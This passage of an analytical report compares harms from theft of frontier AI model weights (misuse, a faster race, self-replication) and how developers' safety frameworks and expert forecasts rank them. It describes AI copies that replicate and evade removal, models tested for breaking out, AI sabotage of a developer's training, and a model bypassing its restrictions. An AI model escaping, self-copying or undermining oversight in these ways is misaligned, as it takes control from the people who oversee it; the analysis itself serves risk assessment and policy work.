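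Governments could also lose this ability without any theft. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train and eight to run. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, somebody could train an equivalent on eight chips after ln(1,250)/ln(*g*) years, which is about six and a half years when *g* is 3 and less than two when *g* is 60. A theft would let somebody run the model on eight chips immediately. These trends may not continue that long, and Barnett wants governments to be able to slow them by restricting research. A theft would do the most damage to his plan if those restrictions were working.

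### What governments could still do

Governments have the best chance of undoing a theft when they know of a single holder. If that holder is a gang, police can seize its computers, question its members and offer lighter sentences to anyone who reveals another copy. They still couldn't be sure they had found every copy, but they could keep watching the people involved.

They can't do this to a powerful state, but they may be able to stop the weights from spreading further. The thief and the victim both benefit if nobody else gets the model. The Soviet Union, whose spies had stolen American bomb designs, later joined the United States in the 1968 treaty to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A similar agreement over a stolen model wouldn't restore the victim's lead, but it could keep the weights away from terrorists.

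Barnett also thinks authorities might be able to contain weights that only a limited group has. That becomes much harder as the group grows. If each holder independently has a 5% chance per year of leaking or losing a copy, the chance that none of them does so in a given year is 95% with one holder, 60% with ten and less than 1% with a hundred.

Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, governments can only make the model less convenient to use. They can order websites to remove it, punish companies that host it and restrict sales of the chips that run it well. If 5,000 people had copies and 99% of them deleted theirs, 50 copies would remain, and anybody with one could upload it again. Protecting the likely targets is more useful, for example by fixing software flaws faster or checking who orders genetic material. Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue protected computers from WannaCry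 even though the tool was public, but many organisations still hadn't installed the fix 59 days after its release.

Copies that run themselves could be even harder to remove, because they can move when found. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which nuclear explosions can produce, to disable electronics on the ground. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres have shielding. The measures would also do terrible damage to everybody else, so a government would need to be confident the copies were about to do something worse. Barnett acknowledges that some self-copying systems could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. Governments would probably treat those as they treated the Conficker worm, by removing what they could and putting up with the rest.

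## How safety rules and experts rank the three harms

Because a theft is so hard to undo, much depends on how well a developer protects its weights beforehand. The strongest protection is expensive and slows research, so the leading developers have published policies on which model abilities would justify it. These developers rarely compare misuse, a faster race and self-replication directly. But a developer implicitly ranks the harms when it calls for stronger protection for a model that can automate AI research than for one that can help make a weapon.

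### How much security each ability calls for

In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added recommended security levels to its policy to help identify where preventing theft matters most (Google DeepMind, 2025). The table compares Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025).

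| Policy | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2+ | SL2+ | SL3 for a large speedup, SL4 for full automation | No level of its own |
| Anthropic's advice to the whole industry | Protection against opportunistic theft for known weapons, roughly SL4 for new ones | No threshold | Roughly SL4 | No threshold |
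| OpenAI | "High" standard, then a halt at "Critical" | Same | Same | No requirement yet |
| EU code | One goal for the whole model, which the developer chooses | Same | Same | Same |

SL2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It means SL2 plus measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, which guard against insiders and well-funded groups without state backing.

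Google DeepMind thinks a leak of a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction could be very damaging, because some of those weapons are hard to defend against. It still recommends only SL2+ security, since the people who would gain most from the help have limited resources and probably couldn't steal the weights. For hacking, it expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage.

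The spread of EternalBlue is a good reason to doubt that the thief and the attacker are the same people, as the reasoning about weapons assumes. A state could lose a stolen model in the same way, to a group that could never have broken into Google.

Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress compared with the past. A thief could use it to build more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. The company doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the speedup to come from models working with its own tools, which would make the weights less useful alone. It recommends SL4 for a model that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. A thief with enough computing power might quickly build AI with abilities far beyond anything else on the list.

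Google DeepMind ranks automated research above weapons based partly on which harm it judges to be worse, but also on who could steal the model and how much the extra security would slow the company's own work.

Anthropic agrees about AI research, but for weapons, the security it calls for depends on whom the model helps. A model that helps people with a basic technical background make known weapons needs protection against opportunistic theft. A model that could do the work of a world-leading specialist in designing new weapons needs roughly SL4 security, because a well-resourced team could both steal it and use it.

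Anthropic's advice on automated research covers thieves backed by leading states, and even theft by the company's own chief executive. Anthropic worries that very fast research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI could upset the global balance of power. It also says that automating AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

OpenAI requires the same security standard for all three abilities it tracks at the level it calls High, and it promised to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate protections. At the High level, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release for weapons and hacking, while for AI that speeds up AI research, it requires only security. OpenAI explains this as preparation for models that can improve themselves.

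OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would fall well short of that.

The EU code requires developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. It groups self-replication and automated AI research under loss of control, and it treats a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat. The security requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, an exemption that reflects the sceptics' argument.

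### How replication dropped off the lists

All three companies used to give autonomous replication more prominence. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, treated autonomy as a separate area of risk, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The current version instead has a level for models that are so stealthy and aware of their situation that the company can't rule out that they could undermine human control. The framework sets no particular security level for these models, although Google DeepMind points out that protecting weights from thieves also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out.

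Anthropic originally planned to strengthen its safeguards automatically once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 it replaced that rule with a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind weren't dangerous enough to justify the stronger safeguards. The current policy has no threshold for replication. The closest one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations using them, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model.

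In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the list of abilities it tracks to a list of research topics. It tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought the ways replication could cause severe harm weren't yet well enough understood, but said it might track replication later.

These were reasonable decisions when the companies made them, but they are weak evidence about a theft now because most of the results that make replication look feasible, including Palisade's, came later. OpenAI's practice also now goes beyond its written list. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. These precautions suggest that OpenAI takes the risk of models escaping seriously, even if its main concern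 is what they might attack.

### Theft compared with other routes to harm

Anthropic made an unusually direct comparison between theft and other threats in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its main security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. For biological weapons, it was worried about many people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. For AI research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

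The argument about jailbreaks is convincing if the thief keeps the copy secret, but much less so if the thief publishes it, since thousands of people could then use the model without a jailbreak. Anthropic was also reasoning about less capable models. Its current advice for fully automated research explicitly includes protection against theft by states, so it has come to treat theft as more important as it considers more capable models.

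### Which promises became weaker

Before 2026, Anthropic's rule was to deploy or even store a model only if its safeguards against misuse and weight theft matched the model's abilities. Since February 2026, the strictest requirements have been recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

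*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds some merit in admitting this rather than keeping promises that Anthropic wouldn't honour. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Google DeepMind already attaches a similar condition to its SL4 recommendation, which it says the whole field must adopt. Both companies therefore make less certain promises about the ability they want to protect most. By contrast, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for models that help with known weapons.

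OpenAI once said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). It now decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to release a model. The EU code also became less specific. A draft from March 2025 set SL3 as the minimum security goal, but the final version let developers choose the level.

Hacking was the first ability to test OpenAI's strictest rule. In August 2026, the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened the protection and encryption of weights and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. Hacking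 was thus the ability that led a developer to stop some of its work, although Google DeepMind puts it at SL2+ and Anthropic has no threshold for it.

### What experts say when someone asks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shows a clear difference in the evidence for the three harms but doesn't rank them by severity. Its writers concluded that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Several developers had been unable to rule out that their new models could help beginners make biological weapons. The writers thought current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving, and they described wide disagreement about how likely it was. The report came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

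Forecasters rank the harms differently. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, to estimate the risk by 2100 of catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median specialist in each subject gave a 12% chance for AI and 3% for an engineered disease. The superforecasters gave about 2% and 0.8%. Both groups considered AI the greater danger, but they disagreed so much about the size of the risk that their ranking is more useful than their estimates.

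*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and put some questions only to randomly chosen groups of them. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, although that is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it. If a narrower question can double the estimate, such answers can't support a precise ranking.

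In the survey, 73% of respondents said that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next 30 years. The same share said so about authoritarian rulers controlling their people. Loss of control was not among the five problems with the highest shares. Experts may therefore worry about misuse more often while considering loss of control more likely to end in extinction.

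None of these surveys asked how dangerous a faster race would be. People usually treat a faster race as a cause of other harms, so it is easy to leave out of a list of disasters.

### Why these are not figures for theft

A forecast about AI and pandemics covers every way AI might contribute, including ordinary use, jailbreaks and open-weight models, so it is not an estimate of the harm a theft would add.

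Another, more relevant survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, from 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 1.5% estimate fell to 0.4% if orders for genetic material had to be screened and models were closed and hard to jailbreak.

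A theft would undo only some of that protection, for one model, until an open-weight model caught up. Suppose it undid half of the 1.1-point reduction for six months. The added risk would be 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.5, or about 0.28 percentage points, roughly one chance in 360. That would be a very large risk from a single theft, though still far below the headline figure. But the assumption that a theft would undo half of the reduction is a guess, and half would be much too high if the thief were a government that kept the model to itself.

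The survey also shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that a model had already done so by the time they published.

### The harms side by side

The table separates biological weapons from hacking because these kinds of misuse differ in almost every way. Entries marked "measured" come from tests or past events, those marked "estimated" come from a calculation or formal assessment, and those marked "argued" come from reasoning alone.

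| | Biological misuse | Hacking | Faster race | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible scale | Millions of deaths (argued) | Tens of billions of dollars, or many deaths if it disables vital services (argued) | People lose control of AI, or one state dominates the rest (argued) | Anything from persistent fraud to a general loss of control (argued) |
| Likelihood after a theft | Low unless a copy reaches people who want mass death (argued) | High (argued) | High if a state takes a powerful unreleased model, otherwise modest (argued) | Low with current models (argued) |
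| Delay | Months or years (argued) | Days or weeks (argued) | Months to lose a lead, probably years to the worst outcome (argued) | 30 to 60 minutes per copy in easy tests (measured) |
| Capability required | Real help for skilled teams, which Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can give (estimated) | Leading models already complete simulated attacks (measured) | A research multiplier well above 2, and many chips (estimated) | Getting computers and avoiding removal; models manage some steps in tests (measured) |
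| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, though health services may contain an outbreak (argued) | Victims can usually restore their systems (measured) | A lead is recoverable, but control may not be (argued) | Complete removal may be impossible (argued) |

Every likelihood entry is argued rather than measured, because nobody has publicly observed what happens after someone steals a leading model. The measured entries mostly concern what models can do in tests. Hacking and copying are much easier to test safely than making a weapon or starting a race, so the gaps in the evidence partly reflect what researchers can study.

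The worst outcomes of a race and of self-replication overlap almost completely. Both involve AI systems that people can no longer control, and a single chain of events could count as either harm.

### How one harm leads to another

Anthropic's policy shows one fairly concrete way that theft could start to speed up the race. If the company is about to have a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen if it learned that a rival had stolen the model. The company could still choose to wait, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

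OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. A thief that put a stolen model on sale might well create that situation. OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and be satisfied that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Caution already has drawbacks for developers, even without a theft. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. These pauses show that developers sometimes choose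 caution despite competition, but they would be harder to justify if a rival had just obtained the same model.

A developer that stopped pausing might give a new model internet access before testing how it behaves. If the model escaped and copied itself, people would call the result self-replication even though the race had caused it.

Several other links are plausible:

- A race can lead to misuse if the thief uses the stolen model to develop a more dangerous one and protects it badly. Google DeepMind mentions progress towards other dangerous abilities among its reasons for recommending SL3.
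- Hacking ability can lead to loss of control. OpenAI warns that a model able to act alone for long periods and bypass its restrictions could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.
- Self-replication can depend on continual misuse, if the copies pay for their computers through fraud as METR suggests.
- An attack with a stolen model could push governments into a race for better AI, much as the first Soviet bomb test did with the hydrogen bomb. It could also frighten them into slowing down, as the Hugging Face attack helped persuade OpenAI to do.

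Because of these links, any single ranking depends on whether one counts harms by cause or by outcome. In an invented example of 1,000 thefts of a future model, 20 end with self-replicating systems that nobody can control, in 15 cases because a developer or thief rushed. Another 12 thefts end in a mass-casualty attack, four of them with a model that a rival built in a hurry and failed to protect.

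Self-replication ranks first when the disasters are counted by how they ended, with 20, compared with 12 for misuse and none for the race. The race ranks first when they are counted by what started them, with 19, compared with eight for misuse and five for self-replication. The second ranking also depends on how many of the 20 escapes were caused by rushing, which nobody knows. If rushing had caused only five, self-replication would lead with 15, and the race would have nine.

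Google DeepMind and Anthropic come closer to counting harms by their cause. They want very strong protection for automated AI research largely because of everything it could speed up. A health ministry preparing for the aftermath of a theft would have more reason to count harms by their result, since it would need vaccines and hospital beds whether or not an AI race had caused the outbreak.
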